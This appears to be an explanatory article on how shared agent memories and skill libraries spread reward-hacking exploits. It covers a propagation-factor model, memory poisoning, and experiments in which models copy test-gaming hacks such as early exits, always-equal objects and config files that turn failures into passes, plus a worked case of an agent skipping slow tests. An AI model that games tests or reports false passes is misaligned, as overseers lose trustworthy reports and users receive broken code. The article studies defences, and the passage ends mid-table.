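# How shared memory and skill libraries spread exploits among AI agents

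## How agents write to and read from shared stores

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) joined to a program that carries out parts of the model's text as commands, such as opening a file, running tests or fetching a page. The program returns the results, and the model then decides what to do next. Many agents can also save what they have learned, as notes, instructions or scripts, in a store that other agents read later. When a saved method is sound, other agents don't have to work it out again. But sometimes the method is an exploit, a way of getting credit for a task or getting around a restriction that the designers did not intend. An exploit can spread through the store just as easily, reaching agents that would never have found it. How easily this happens depends on how the stores work, particularly on what gets saved in them.

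### Why an agent needs a store

A model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that change with experience, starts from the fact that these weights typically stay fixed after deployment, so the model learns nothing lasting from its work. Its knowledge of the current task is in its context, the text it can read at that moment: the request, the commands so far and their results. A context has limited room and belongs to a single instance, one running copy of the model working on its own task.

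By default, an agent built on Anthropic's agent service starts each session with a fresh context and loses whatever state it built up when the session ends, according to *Using agent memory*, the AI company's guide for developers. An agent that spends an hour discovering that a project builds only with one unusual compiler setting will have to rediscover it in the next session.

Agents can keep information by writing it to a shared store, which is any place outside the model's weights that several instances or sessions can write to and read from. The store changes the text a model starts from without changing the model.

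Three designs from 2023 set the pattern for agents' memory and skill libraries. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent retried tasks it had failed, each time with a short written account of its own mistakes in the context. It completed 130 of 134 household chores in a text-based simulator, although its memory held only the last three accounts. *Generative Agents* (2023) gave simulated characters a running log of everything they observed and a formula for choosing which observations to show the model. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent for the video game Minecraft saved working programs, under names like craftStoneShovel, in a "skill library" and built later programs from them.

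### One cycle, step by step

An entry takes effect through writing, retrieval and use: something saves it, a search fetches it for a later task, and the agent on that task acts on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, have a compact notation for the first two. Writing is

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

and reading is

$$c_t = \mathrm{retrieve}(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

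Here $t$ numbers the sessions, with one task to each. $M_t$ is everything in the store once session $t$ is over, and $M_0$ is the empty store. The record of session $t$, written $\tau_t$, holds the user's request $x_t$, every action the agent took, what came back from each action, and the agent's final answer. $U$ stands for whatever the system does to turn the old store and the new record into the new store. It may extract facts, rewrite them, merge them with older entries or link them together. On the reading side, $c_t$ is the text that the search fetches for the request $x_t$, and the system places it beside the request before the model starts to reason. (Yang and colleagues write the search as $\rho$.)

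The two lines depend on each other. The fetched text $c_t$ influences what the agent does and therefore the record $\tau_t$, which in turn influences $M_t$, the store that the next session will search. Yang and colleagues have in mind one agent working through its sessions in order, but their notation has no symbol for the agent. The same two lines therefore describe a shared store without any change, since session 4 could belong to one agent and session 5 to another that runs on a different company's model.

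The cycle begins when a task ends and the result is evaluated by a test suite, a signal from the environment, or another model. Voyager used a second instance of GPT-4 to decide from the game state whether the program had achieved its task. Shinn and colleagues tried several methods of evaluation, including exact comparison with a known answer and, for programming, tests that the model had written itself. They list reliance on the model's ability to evaluate itself as a disadvantage of their approach.

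Any such verdict is a proxy, and reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what it is there to check. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that runs a code submission against some test cases and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. A submission can earn the 1 by interfering with the evaluation. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score, but reward hacking can also happen without training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "deployment-time reward hacking" for when an agent takes a shortcut from its memory because the shortcut was associated with success in the past, even though it works against what the user wants.

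After an attempt is judged, the next step is extraction. A model condenses the full record, which runs to many pages. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this step unusually explicitly. After each attempt, the model writes two short texts, a strategy for how to act and a description of the situations in which the strategy applies. The new skill enters the library if and only if the attempt earned a reward of 1, meaning that the environment reported success. In the same household simulator that Shinn and colleagues used, the agent reached a success rate of 97.5%, against 90.8% for the best method that trained the model without a library.

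An agent on Anthropic's service edits the files in its store while it works, with no separate verdict first. A later job may then rework what several sessions wrote. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes one that reads a store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged, stale entries replaced and new insights added. The original store doesn't change, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one.

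Retrieval usually works by similarity. A separate model computes an embedding for each entry, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $a$ is the embedding of the new request and $b$ that of a stored entry, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which comes close to 1 when the two lists point the same way. Voyager fetched the five programs whose descriptions lay nearest to the new situation. *Generative Agents* combined similarity with two other signals:

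$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}.$$

Relevance is the cosine similarity, recency decays exponentially with time, and importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns to the entry. The $\alpha$ terms are weights. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets them all to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. None of its terms measures whether an entry is true or whether the work behind it was done well.

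Some products don't use this kind of search. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes into every session. Anthropic's agent service presents a store as a folder, gives the agent the folder's location, and relies on the agent to open the right files.

Once an agent retrieves an entry, it becomes part of the context, and the model may follow it, adapt it or ignore it. A note presented as the lesson of an earlier success looks like advice from a colleague, and the material that would give a reader reason to doubt it is usually gone. *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation's overview for teams that build such systems, warns that a mistaken conclusion in a summary can survive after its supporting material has dropped out of the context. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an object from "activation authority",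 the right of a stored object to influence a later decision. Many systems grant both together.

Some libraries also keep score. In Skill1 each skill $s$ has a running average of outcomes, which can be written

$$v(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, v(s) + \alpha\, r,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the latest task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\alpha$ (a different quantity from the weights above) sets how fast old results fade. Every skill that the search returned gets the update, including those the agent passed over. When the library reaches its limit of 5,000 skills, the system discards the one with the lowest product of $v(s)$ and the logarithm of the number of times agents have selected it. This is a sensible way of retiring skills that do not help. It also means that a skill which produces a pass every time, by whatever means, will be among the last to go.

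### Kinds of store and how far they reach

Agents use entries differently depending on the type of store. An agent memory holds saved notes, lessons or records of past tasks, which the agent reads as information. A skill is a reusable bundle of instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task, and the agent follows it as a procedure. A tool repository holds programs that the agent runs, often without reading their code. Shao and colleagues describe two ways an agent acquires tools. It can write a tool during one task and keep it for the next, or it can search public sources such as the code-hosting site GitHub.

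The boundary between memories and skills is loose. Voyager's skills are programs, while Skill1's are plain text. The Agentic AI Foundation's distinction between instructions that people have approved and notes that an agent wrote during a task may be more useful. Both can be stored in similar files in the same project, and if nothing marks the difference, agents can end up treating a passing observation as a rule.

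How far an exploit can spread depends on which agents read the store. The narrowest scope is one agent across its own sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* describes such a store for Codex, the company's coding agent. A background process turns earlier conversations into files on the user's computer, covering preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, and later sessions receive them. The feature is off by default. Claude Code's notes have a similar reach. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude writes them for itself from the user's corrections and preferences, and keeps a separate set for each code repository.

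A team of agents can also share a store. On Anthropic's service, a developer can attach one store to many sessions, and what one session writes there is available to the others. Each session can have up to eight stores. Access is read-and-write by default, but the developer can choose read-only, which the guide recommends for sessions that only consult reference material. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* promotes the feature as a way for agents to improve across sessions and "share what they've learned with each other".

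Some stores serve many users of one product. Claude Tag, which answers questions and does work inside an organisation's chat channels, organises its memory by channel and ties none of it to individual people. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that Claude saves some facts unprompted, and that anything it saves in a public channel becomes available across the whole workspace, so a decision saved in the data engineers' public channel can affect an answer in the analysts' channel. In a private channel, Claude can read the workspace's memory but writes only to that channel's own memory. GitHub says its assistant Copilot likewise makes facts about a code repository available to every user who has access to Copilot's memory for that repository.

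OpenAI's equivalent shares the agent more widely than its memory. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares across an organisation, and which "get better as teams use them". *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that an agent's memory belongs to the individual user in ChatGPT and to the channel in Slack, and that nothing passes between the two. A bad lesson from one person's ChatGPT session should therefore stay with that person, but the same lesson learned in a Slack channel is available to everyone in the channel.

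Public marketplaces and repositories have the widest scope, because anyone can publish a skill or tool there and anyone's agent can install it. The Anthropic and OpenAI stores just described are shared within one workspace at most, while an entry in a public marketplace can reach agents whose owners don't know one another.

### Shared weights and shared stores

All copies of a model have the same weights, so they share its flaws even without a shared store. For example, if a model tends to cheat when its tests won't pass, every copy has that tendency.

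A flaw in the weights gives each instance the same chance of finding an exploit, but each must find it independently, in its own context. With a store, only one instance has to find the exploit, and the rest can read it. Suppose, for illustration, that an instance finds a certain exploit unaided on one task in a hundred. Without a store, about one in every hundred instances, each doing one task, will use it. Now add a store that saves the exploit when it first turns up. The chance that at least one of the first hundred instances finds it is about 63%. If one does, and the search then retrieves the entry for half of the later instances and half of those follow it, about 25 of the next hundred will use the exploit, compared with about one without the store.

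The figure of 25 depends entirely on the two halves, and in a real system either might be close to zero. The propagation factor, which multiplies a small share of exploits in each round, determines whether the number then rises or falls from one round of agents to the next.

A shared store can carry what one agent has learned to a different model, which weights cannot do. The Voyager experiments hinted at this. Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's finished skill library to AutoGPT, a different agent program that had failed all twelve of its attempts at four new tasks. With the library, AutoGPT succeeded in four of twelve attempts. Both programs ran on GPT-4, so the experiment showed useful skills passing between agents but not between models. Hu and colleagues have since shown exploits passing between models. Agents built on small open-weight models, which had learned to cheat during training,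 led stronger models from other companies to cheat as well, through shared code and through shared memory. The exploit began in one model's weights and reached the others as text, though not every model that saw the exploits adopted them.

Replacing the model therefore does not remove the exploit from the store. The Agentic AI Foundation lists as an advantage of memory files that they need not depend on any one provider's model, and for ordinary notes this is an advantage. But if a company retrains or replaces a model with a bad habit and leaves the store unchanged, the old model's notes will pass the habit to the new one. However, people can read a text store and delete entries from it, which nobody can yet do in a comparable way with a model's weights. Anthropic's stores keep a version of every change and record which session made it.

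### A skipped test

Suppose a coding agent, A, is tidying up a company's invoicing code. It makes its changes and runs the tests, but three of them exceed the test server's ten-minute limit. After two more tries, A marks those three tests to be skipped. The test program runs the rest, finds no failures and reports a pass.

The system now has a record $\tau_t$ that ends in success, so the reward is 1. A model condenses the record into a skill with the description "Test suite times out on the server" and the strategy "Mark the slow tests as skipped and run the suite again; it will pass." Everything in the skill is true, and under a rule like the one in Skill1, where success is the only condition for entry, it goes into the library.

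A week later agent B, perhaps running on a different model, is changing the software that handles deliveries. Its tests time out too, but for a different reason. They have correctly exposed a bug, an infinite loop created by one of B's own changes. B searches for tests that time out on the server. The stored description is nearly identical, so its cosine similarity is high, and the entry is also recent. The entry is added to B's context as $c_t$, a method that has worked before.

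B might look for the loop anyway. If it follows the entry instead, it skips the tests, the program reports a pass, and the fault reaches customers.

No step in this cycle established whether the invoices or the deliveries worked. The test program counted failures among the tests it ran, and the entry rule checked the reward. The model that wrote the skill recorded what A had done before the pass, and the search compared two descriptions. B had at most to decide whether the advice fitted its problem, and the advice appeared to fit. Every later step depended on the first test result, and A had changed what that result measured.

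A's shortcut may have done little harm, since its tests were merely slow and its code may have been good. The damage came when the same advice reached a task where the timeout indicated a real problem. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that local success is evidence that an update is useful, but not permission to reuse it more broadly. They add that content can be legitimate where it arose and become unsafe when reused outside the conditions that made it legitimate. No one in the example intended harm, but memory poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately plants a false entry, relies on the same path through the store.

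B's pass then feeds back into the library and moves the running average of A's skill closer to 1. B's record, which also ends in success, can yield a second skill with much the same advice in different words. When Yang and colleagues trace a planted instruction, they count retrievals of the original entry separately from retrievals of entries that later sessions wrote or rewrote. The distinction matters for cleanup because deleting A's skill would leave B's in place, with a delivery task as its apparent origin and no mention of A.

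## When a stored exploit spreads and when it dies out

In the skipped-test example, agent B copied a shortcut that agent A had saved. Whether the shortcut spreads further depends on the agents after B. A rare shortcut becomes common if exploits make up a larger share of what each agent passes on than of what it received. Otherwise, it fades. Hu and colleagues used a mathematical model of a chain of coding agents to derive the condition that determines which happens.

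### The propagation factor

The agents in the chain work one after another. Each makes many attempts at programming tasks, and before every attempt it reads a few of the previous agent's solutions to other tasks. All of these solutions passed an automated test, but the test can be fooled, so some may be exploits. Only the agent's own passing solutions go on to the next agent. The model needs four quantities:

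- $x_t$ is the share of exploits among the passing solutions at step $t$.
- $k$ is the number of earlier solutions an agent reads before each attempt.
- $\theta_1$ is the chance that an attempt produces an exploit when exactly one of those $k$ solutions is an exploit.
- $u_0$ is the chance that an attempt passes honestly when none of them is. (Strictly, it counts every pass that the researchers' criterion does not confirm as an exploit.)

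Suppose $x_t$ is small and the agent draws its $k$ solutions at random. The chance that exactly one of them is an exploit is $k x_t (1-x_t)^{k-1}$, which is close to $k x_t$. The chance of drawing two or more is of the order of $x_t^2$, small enough to ignore. The model also assumes that an agent which sees no exploit never produces one. An attempt therefore yields an exploit with probability of about $k\theta_1 x_t$. Nearly all attempts have only honest solutions to read, so the overall pass rate is close to $u_0$. Dividing the exploits by all the passes gives the next share:

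$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1\,x_t}{u_0} = R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

$R$ is the propagation factor. A small share of exploits grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

### Why hard tasks favour exploits

Harder tasks shrink the denominator, so the same number of exploits makes up a larger share of the solutions available to the next agent. For illustration, suppose each attempt reads five solutions, $\theta_1$ is 0.06, and 1% of the solutions in circulation are exploits. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 will read an exploit and about 3 will copy it. If the tasks are easy and $u_0$ is 0.9, about 900 honest solutions also pass, and exploits make up 3 of the 903 solutions the next agent can read, or 0.33%. If the tasks are hard and $u_0$ is 0.2, only about 200 honest solutions pass, and the same three exploits make up 1.5%.

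| Step | Easy tasks ($R = 0.33$) | Hard tasks ($R = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.037% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.012% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 7.6% |

The table multiplies by $R$ each time, which becomes less accurate as the share rises. At a share of 7.6%, agents read at least one exploit in about a third of attempts and two or more in one attempt in twenty.

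The agents in the two columns are equally willing to cheat. Exploits spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute them. Hu and colleagues point out that difficulty may also change $\theta_1$ in practice. A more capable model could have a lower $R$ because it solves more tasks honestly, or a higher $R$ because it is better at making a copied exploit work.

Reading twice as many solutions does not necessarily double $R$, because $\theta_1$ is the value for one exploit among $k$ solutions and may fall as $k$ grows. For example, one odd solution among ten may be less persuasive than one among three.

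### Estimates for real models

Hu and colleagues estimated $R$ for two Google models, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro, with $k = 5$. The exploit ended the test program with a success signal before any check could fail. To estimate $\theta_1$, they had each model attempt each task eight times after reading one such exploit and four solutions that had passed a stricter test. To estimate $u_0$, they had it make eight more attempts after reading five solutions that had passed the stricter test, and none of these attempts produced a confirmed exploit. They did this for a full set of 163 tasks and for a harder subset of tasks that the model solved at most half the time on its own.

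Gemini-3.5-Flash had an $R$ below 1 on both sets, and so did Gemini-3.1-Pro on the full set. For Gemini-3.1-Pro on hard tasks, the estimate was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploit came with code comments justifying it, and below 1 without them. The interval is wide, but all of it is above 1, so the evidence that $R$ exceeds 1 with the comments is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value. Consistent with these estimates, exploits faded in the actual chains of Gemini-3.5-Flash on both sets and of Gemini-3.1-Pro on the full set. In Gemini-3.1-Pro's hard-task chains, the share of exploits jumped between the second and third steps and stayed high.

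The researchers also tested dilution directly by mixing ready-made correct solutions into what each Gemini-3.1-Pro agent handed on. If a fraction $\pi$ of the candidate solutions comes from this supply, the factor becomes

$$R(\pi) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,k\,\theta_1}{(1-\pi)\,u_0 + \pi}.$$

The estimated point where $R(\pi) = 1$ was $\pi \approx 0.53$. With no supplied solutions, exploits grew along the chains. At $\pi = 0.36$ they persisted, and at 0.53 and 0.69 they declined. At 0.69, all three chains had stopped passing on exploits by the third step. This supports the model well, because the conditions differed only in the supply of correct solutions and exploits began to decline roughly where the formula predicted. In the illustrative hard case above, a supply of about 9% would be enough to bring $R$ down to 1. A reviewer can also lower $R$ if it rejects exploits more often than other solutions.

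### After the source has left

$R$ is an average, so an exploit can still die out by chance when $R$ predicts growth, if one agent happens not to produce it. In the illustrative hard case, each attempt at the first step has a 0.3% chance of yielding an exploit. An agent that makes 100 attempts has a 26% chance of producing at least one, so the exploit dies out immediately about three times in four, even though $R$ is 1.5. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of producing at least one is 95%.

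Hu and colleagues prove a theorem about this. The original source of the exploit supplies solutions to the first agent only and then drops out, leaving a share $x_0$. Pick some higher share $\varepsilon$. The theorem requires that attempts pass at no less than some minimum rate, and that an agent reading a share $x$ between $x_0$ and $\varepsilon$ hands on, in expectation, at least $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Above $\varepsilon$, it must hand on at least $\lambda\varepsilon$. The code and comments may change along the chain as long as these conditions hold. Now choose a growth rate $r$ between 1 and $\lambda$, a number of steps $J$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. If every agent makes enough attempts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share reaches $\varepsilon$ within

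$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\log(\varepsilon/x_0)}{\log r} \right\rceil$$

steps and stays at or above it for the next $J$.

So an exploit can become established without anyone continuing to supply it. But "enough attempts" can be a very large number. Even with the most favourable choice of $r$, the theorem requires more than 260,000 attempts per agent for a starting share of 1%, a target of 10%, $\lambda = 1.5$, a minimum pass rate of 20%, ten further steps and a 5% risk of failure. The chains in the experiments drew on at most 163 tasks. The theorem's bound is sufficient but probably far higher than necessary, so it is of little use for predicting how long an exploit will last in a chain of ordinary size.

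### Rediscovery and copying

The chain model starts with an exploit already in circulation. The earlier comparison of instances with and without a store began with none, and it can be put in general terms. If each of $N$ instances finds the exploit independently with probability $p$, about $Np$ of them will have it without a store. With a store, what matters is the chance of at least one discovery:

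$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for the chance that at least one agent in a population starts to misbehave. Once an exploit has been discovered and stored, suppose $M$ later instances use the store, a fraction $g$ of them retrieve the entry, and a fraction $a$ of those adopt it. Then about $Mga$ instances copy the exploit.

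When an exploit is rarer than in the earlier example, the outcomes differ more widely. The store usually makes little difference but occasionally makes a very large one. Suppose $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and 200 instances have run so far. The chance that the store has the exploit is only 18%. But if it does, and 30% of the next 1,000 instances retrieve it and half of those follow it, 150 will use it, compared with about one without the store.

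Making discovery rarer helps less as the population grows. With 10,000 instances and the same $p$, at least one discovery is practically certain, and if training halves $p$, the chance is still 99.3%. The formula assumes instances are independent, but Wu and colleagues warn that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. For a given average number of discoveries, clustering would lower the chance of at least one, though several instances might then find the exploit together.

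The comparison matters most if agents adopt exploits far more readily than they invent them. Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this in 20 simulated scenarios. On ordinary tasks, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers gave them a history that broke off just before such an action and told them to continue, they took it in 40–95%. An agent's own apparent history probably influences it more than a stored note would, so these figures are better evidence that a gap between adoption and invention exists than of how large it is.

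Rediscovery and copying also combine when $R$ is below 1. Let $c$ be the small share of passing solutions that are independently discovered exploits. Then

$$x_{t+1} \approx c + R\,x_t,$$

and the share settles at $c/(1-R)$. With $R = 0.33$ the store raises the level by half, and with $R = 0.9$ it raises it tenfold. An exploit that cannot take over can still be much more common than it would be without the store.

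### Similarity search

Most stores do not retrieve entries at random. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted 10 unsafe records among 100 good ones. The unsafe records made up 9% of the store but 48% of the entries retrieved (23 of 48), about five times their share. If an exploit had the same advantage in the illustrative easy case, $R$ would rise from 0.33 to about 1.8. However, the unsafe records were worded to resemble common requests, and the test used only 12 queries. An exploit that an agent saves during ordinary work might have a smaller advantage or none, and one with a narrow description could be retrieved less often than under random sampling.

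A larger store doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, found that good records diluted the bad ones as the store grew, but the overall rate of corrupted behaviour was still about 39–44% with 500 records. On one of the two memory systems, searching by meaning alone, without keyword matching, lowered the rate to about 21%. So the search method can substantially change exposure even when the store's contents stay the same.

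Similarity search also tends to match hard tasks with entries from other hard tasks of the same kind, where honest solutions are scarce. The average $R$ could therefore be below 1 for the whole store but above 1 for a group of tasks within it. The results for Gemini-3.1-Pro suggest that this is a real possibility, since its $R$ was below 1 on the full set and above 1 on hard tasks with justified exploits.

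### Changing readiness to adopt

The simple recursion holds the chances of adoption and honest success fixed. In the hard-task chains of Gemini-3.1-Pro, justifications became more frequent and more persuasive from step to step, so an estimate of $R$ from the bare exploit would have been too low for the later steps. Copying can also weaken an entry. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a simulation of attacks that pass between assistants through shared documents, assistants often kept the attacker's message but reworded the instruction to pass it on, so fewer of them could spread it further.

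Even with fixed probabilities, $R$ applies only while the exploit's share is small, because it depends on the response to a single exploit. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told language models how many of their ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature. As that number grew, the chance that a model accepted the claim followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. For one plausible claim, the chance reached 50% when three expert peers accepted it, but it took about nine if the peers were unreliable. These were small models judging weather forecasts, and it is unclear how far the result applies to code.

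If exploits do work this way, $R$ can be very misleading. Suppose, again for illustration, that an agent reads five solutions and its chance of producing an exploit is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9 when zero to five of them are exploits, and that a fifth of its other attempts pass honestly. $R$ is then zero. If exploits make up 10% of the stored solutions, their share falls below 6% at the next step, but if they make up 50%, it rises to 72%. The exploit would die out if one agent saved it once, but could take over if a prolific agent filled the store with it. It might also be hard to remove afterwards. In simulated populations of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that once every agent held a belief, it remained universal after they withdrew the pressure that had established it.

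### Old entries

A chain keeps only the latest agent's work, whereas many stores keep old entries. Suppose a store begins with one batch of solutions, 1% of them exploits, and agents sampling from the whole store then add five more batches of the same size, one after another. In the illustrative easy case, the share of exploits falls only to 0.33%, compared with 0.004% in the chain, even though the number of exploits doubles. In the hard case, the share rises to 2.0%, compared with 7.6% in the chain. Under random sampling the threshold is still $R = 1$, but accumulation slows both growth and decline, so the chain model overstates how quickly an exploit takes over or disappears. Hu and colleagues also ran experiments with a memory that kept old entries, but their estimates of $R$ come from the chains.

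Old entries can also lead to new ones, as A's skill did in the skipped-test example. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested agents that kept records of past tasks but discarded each lesson after use. In all four settings, their task success rate was 3 to 28 percentage points higher than that of agents that kept their lessons. The experiment concerned ordinary errors, not exploits.

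In a simulation with 30 assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections, directly or indirectly. Across the larger runs, assistants infected early passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. Some lines of infection stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed because the documents were still in circulation.

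## Experiments in which reward hacking passes from agent to agent

The estimates of $R$ for the two Gemini models come from a larger set of experiments that Hu and colleagues ran at Meta and Duke University and published in September 2026. They trained small models to cheat on programming tests, let other models read the results, and counted how often those models cheated too. In the main experiments, nobody planted an instruction to pass the cheating on.

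### How the source agents learned to cheat

The tasks were 1,624 difficult problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive-programming puzzles. The researchers held back 163 of them for the experiments on spread. For each problem an agent submits a Python program, plus any extra files it wants to add, and a widely used test program runs the submission on up to ten test cases. This test program is leaky. It runs the submission inside its own process and loads the extra files, so a submission can interfere with the verdict. Hu and colleagues studied three ways of doing so:

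- ending the test program early with a success signal, before it records a failure;
- returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with;
- adding a configuration file that turns failures into passes in the test report.

Training had three stages. The models first read about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned such tricks and described them as misbehaviour. These stood in for what a coding model might learn about test software from its ordinary training text. The recipe for the documents came from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an earlier project whose training tasks were open to the same three kinds of hack. The models then trained on 50,000 everyday conversations, from which the researchers had removed any that mentioned the tricks. The final stage was 500 steps of reinforcement learning, in which most of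 the reward depended on passing the leaky test program. The prompt at this stage did not mention cheating, but all four models started doing it.

In parallel runs without the documents, the prompt described the tricks instead. Telling the models not to use them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it.

The experiments on spread used two of the document-trained models as sources. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the tests early. A judge model read the reasoning that accompanied their confirmed hacks and found that Gemma's hid the trick every time, while Qwen's hid or disguised it about 30% of the time. A store that keeps an agent's explanation but discards its code could therefore lose the only visible sign of the hack.

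### Confirming a hack

A submission can pass a leaky test program by solving the task or by cheating, so Hu and colleagues added two checks. A detector searched the submitted files for the three tricks. A strict checker ran the program in isolation, without the usual test program, and compared its answers with the expected ones as plain text. None of the three tricks works against this comparison. A submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained a trick the detector found, passed the leaky test program and failed the strict checker.

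Both checks are needed. The code for a trick may never run, or may accompany a correct solution that would have passed anyway, and a submission can fail the strict checker for reasons unrelated to cheating. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with the label in every case.

That inspection covered only positive labels, and the criterion misses some cheating. A program that contains the expected answers passes the strict checker, which uses the same test inputs, and the Qwen models did some of this during training. The rates below therefore cover only three particular hacks, and total cheating may be higher.

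### Copying from a library of passing solutions

In the simplest experiment, which had one step, Hu and colleagues told each target model that it was a software engineer on a team with a shared library of solutions. They said that all the solutions had passed the automated grader and that the model looked at a few of them before writing its own. The target then saw three, five or ten of the source's passing submissions, all for other tasks, and wrote one solution without feedback. The propagation rate is the share of the target's code submissions that were confirmed hacks.

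With ten examples from the Qwen source, the rate was 84.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 76.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The source is a small model that anyone can download, and by most measures it is much weaker at programming than any of these four.

The number of examples mattered a lot for some of the fourteen targets and little for others. Going from three examples to ten raised Qwen3-235B from 9.2% to 40.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 51.5% to 84.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 69.1% to 76.5%.

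The form of the hack also mattered. With ten examples from the Gemma source, Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 18.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a configuration file looks like test infrastructure that a team might reuse, whereas Gemma's typical submission, a program that did nothing but exit, had no apparent connection with the task.

Most of the open-weight targets stayed near zero. The researchers think a target needs both the ability to make the hack work and the willingness to use it, so a low rate can reflect a lack of either. A small model may not recognise the trick or manage to reproduce it. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so unwillingness is the more likely explanation for its low rate, although the experiment did not measure ability and willingness separately.

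The controls suggest that the targets were responding to the presence of the hack in the code, however it came to be there. When the source had gone through the reinforcement learning without the documents, the rate was 0% for every target. When it had read the documents but skipped the reinforcement learning, the rate never exceeded 2.1%. So reading a small model's code does not by itself lead a stronger model to cheat. The researchers also told an ordinary Gemma model, with no special training, to use the early exit and encourage others to adopt it. Its passing submissions contained about as many hacks as the trained source's, and the hack spread at similar rates.

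### Excuses that improve along a chain

Each of Hu and colleagues' chains had six agents after the source, all running on the same model. On hard tasks, the configuration-file hack remained common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents, and it persisted at declining rates with several other models. The early exit persisted with Claude Opus 5 and became substantially more common with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether agents read three, five or ten examples.

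Along with this growth, the agents' justifications became more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the justifications in the comments attached to the early-exit hacks in nine Gemini 3.1 Pro chains, from 0 (no justification) to 5 (one that might convince a careful engineer). The researchers also read the submissions and found that later agents had surrounded the early exit with otherwise normal code.

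Hu and colleagues then used the sixth agent of such a chain as a new source. With ten examples, its version of the early exit raised the propagation rate from 15.6% to 87.1% for Qwen3-235B, from 14.7% to 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 18.6% to 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 0% to 1.4%.

The estimates of $R$ with and without comments suggest that the comments accounted for much of the spread, though not all of it, since a stronger model had also rewritten the code around the trick. The set-up did not reward agents for being persuasive, but selection may explain why the comments were. If agents more often copy hacks that come with good excuses, and copy the excuse along with the hack, good excuses will accumulate without anyone intending it.

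### Shared memory

The one-step experiment used a fixed library of examples, but Hu and colleagues also tested a memory that grew as the agents worked. In each round, the source and the target independently solved the same new task. Both submissions then went into the shared memory with their pass or fail grades, and the target could read all of it in later rounds. Each run lasted 12 rounds, with 30 runs for each of three random seeds. The rate is again the share of the target's code submissions that were confirmed hacks, this time across all rounds.

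The table compares these rates with the one-step rates for ten examples. "Rewritten early exit" is the version from the sixth agent in the Gemini 3.1 Pro chain.

| Target | Configuration file, one step | Configuration file, shared memory | Rewritten early exit, one step | Rewritten early exit, shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% | 43.8% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 4.3% | 59.8% | 7.3% |
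| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% | 83.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% | 87.1% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% | 24.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 6.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
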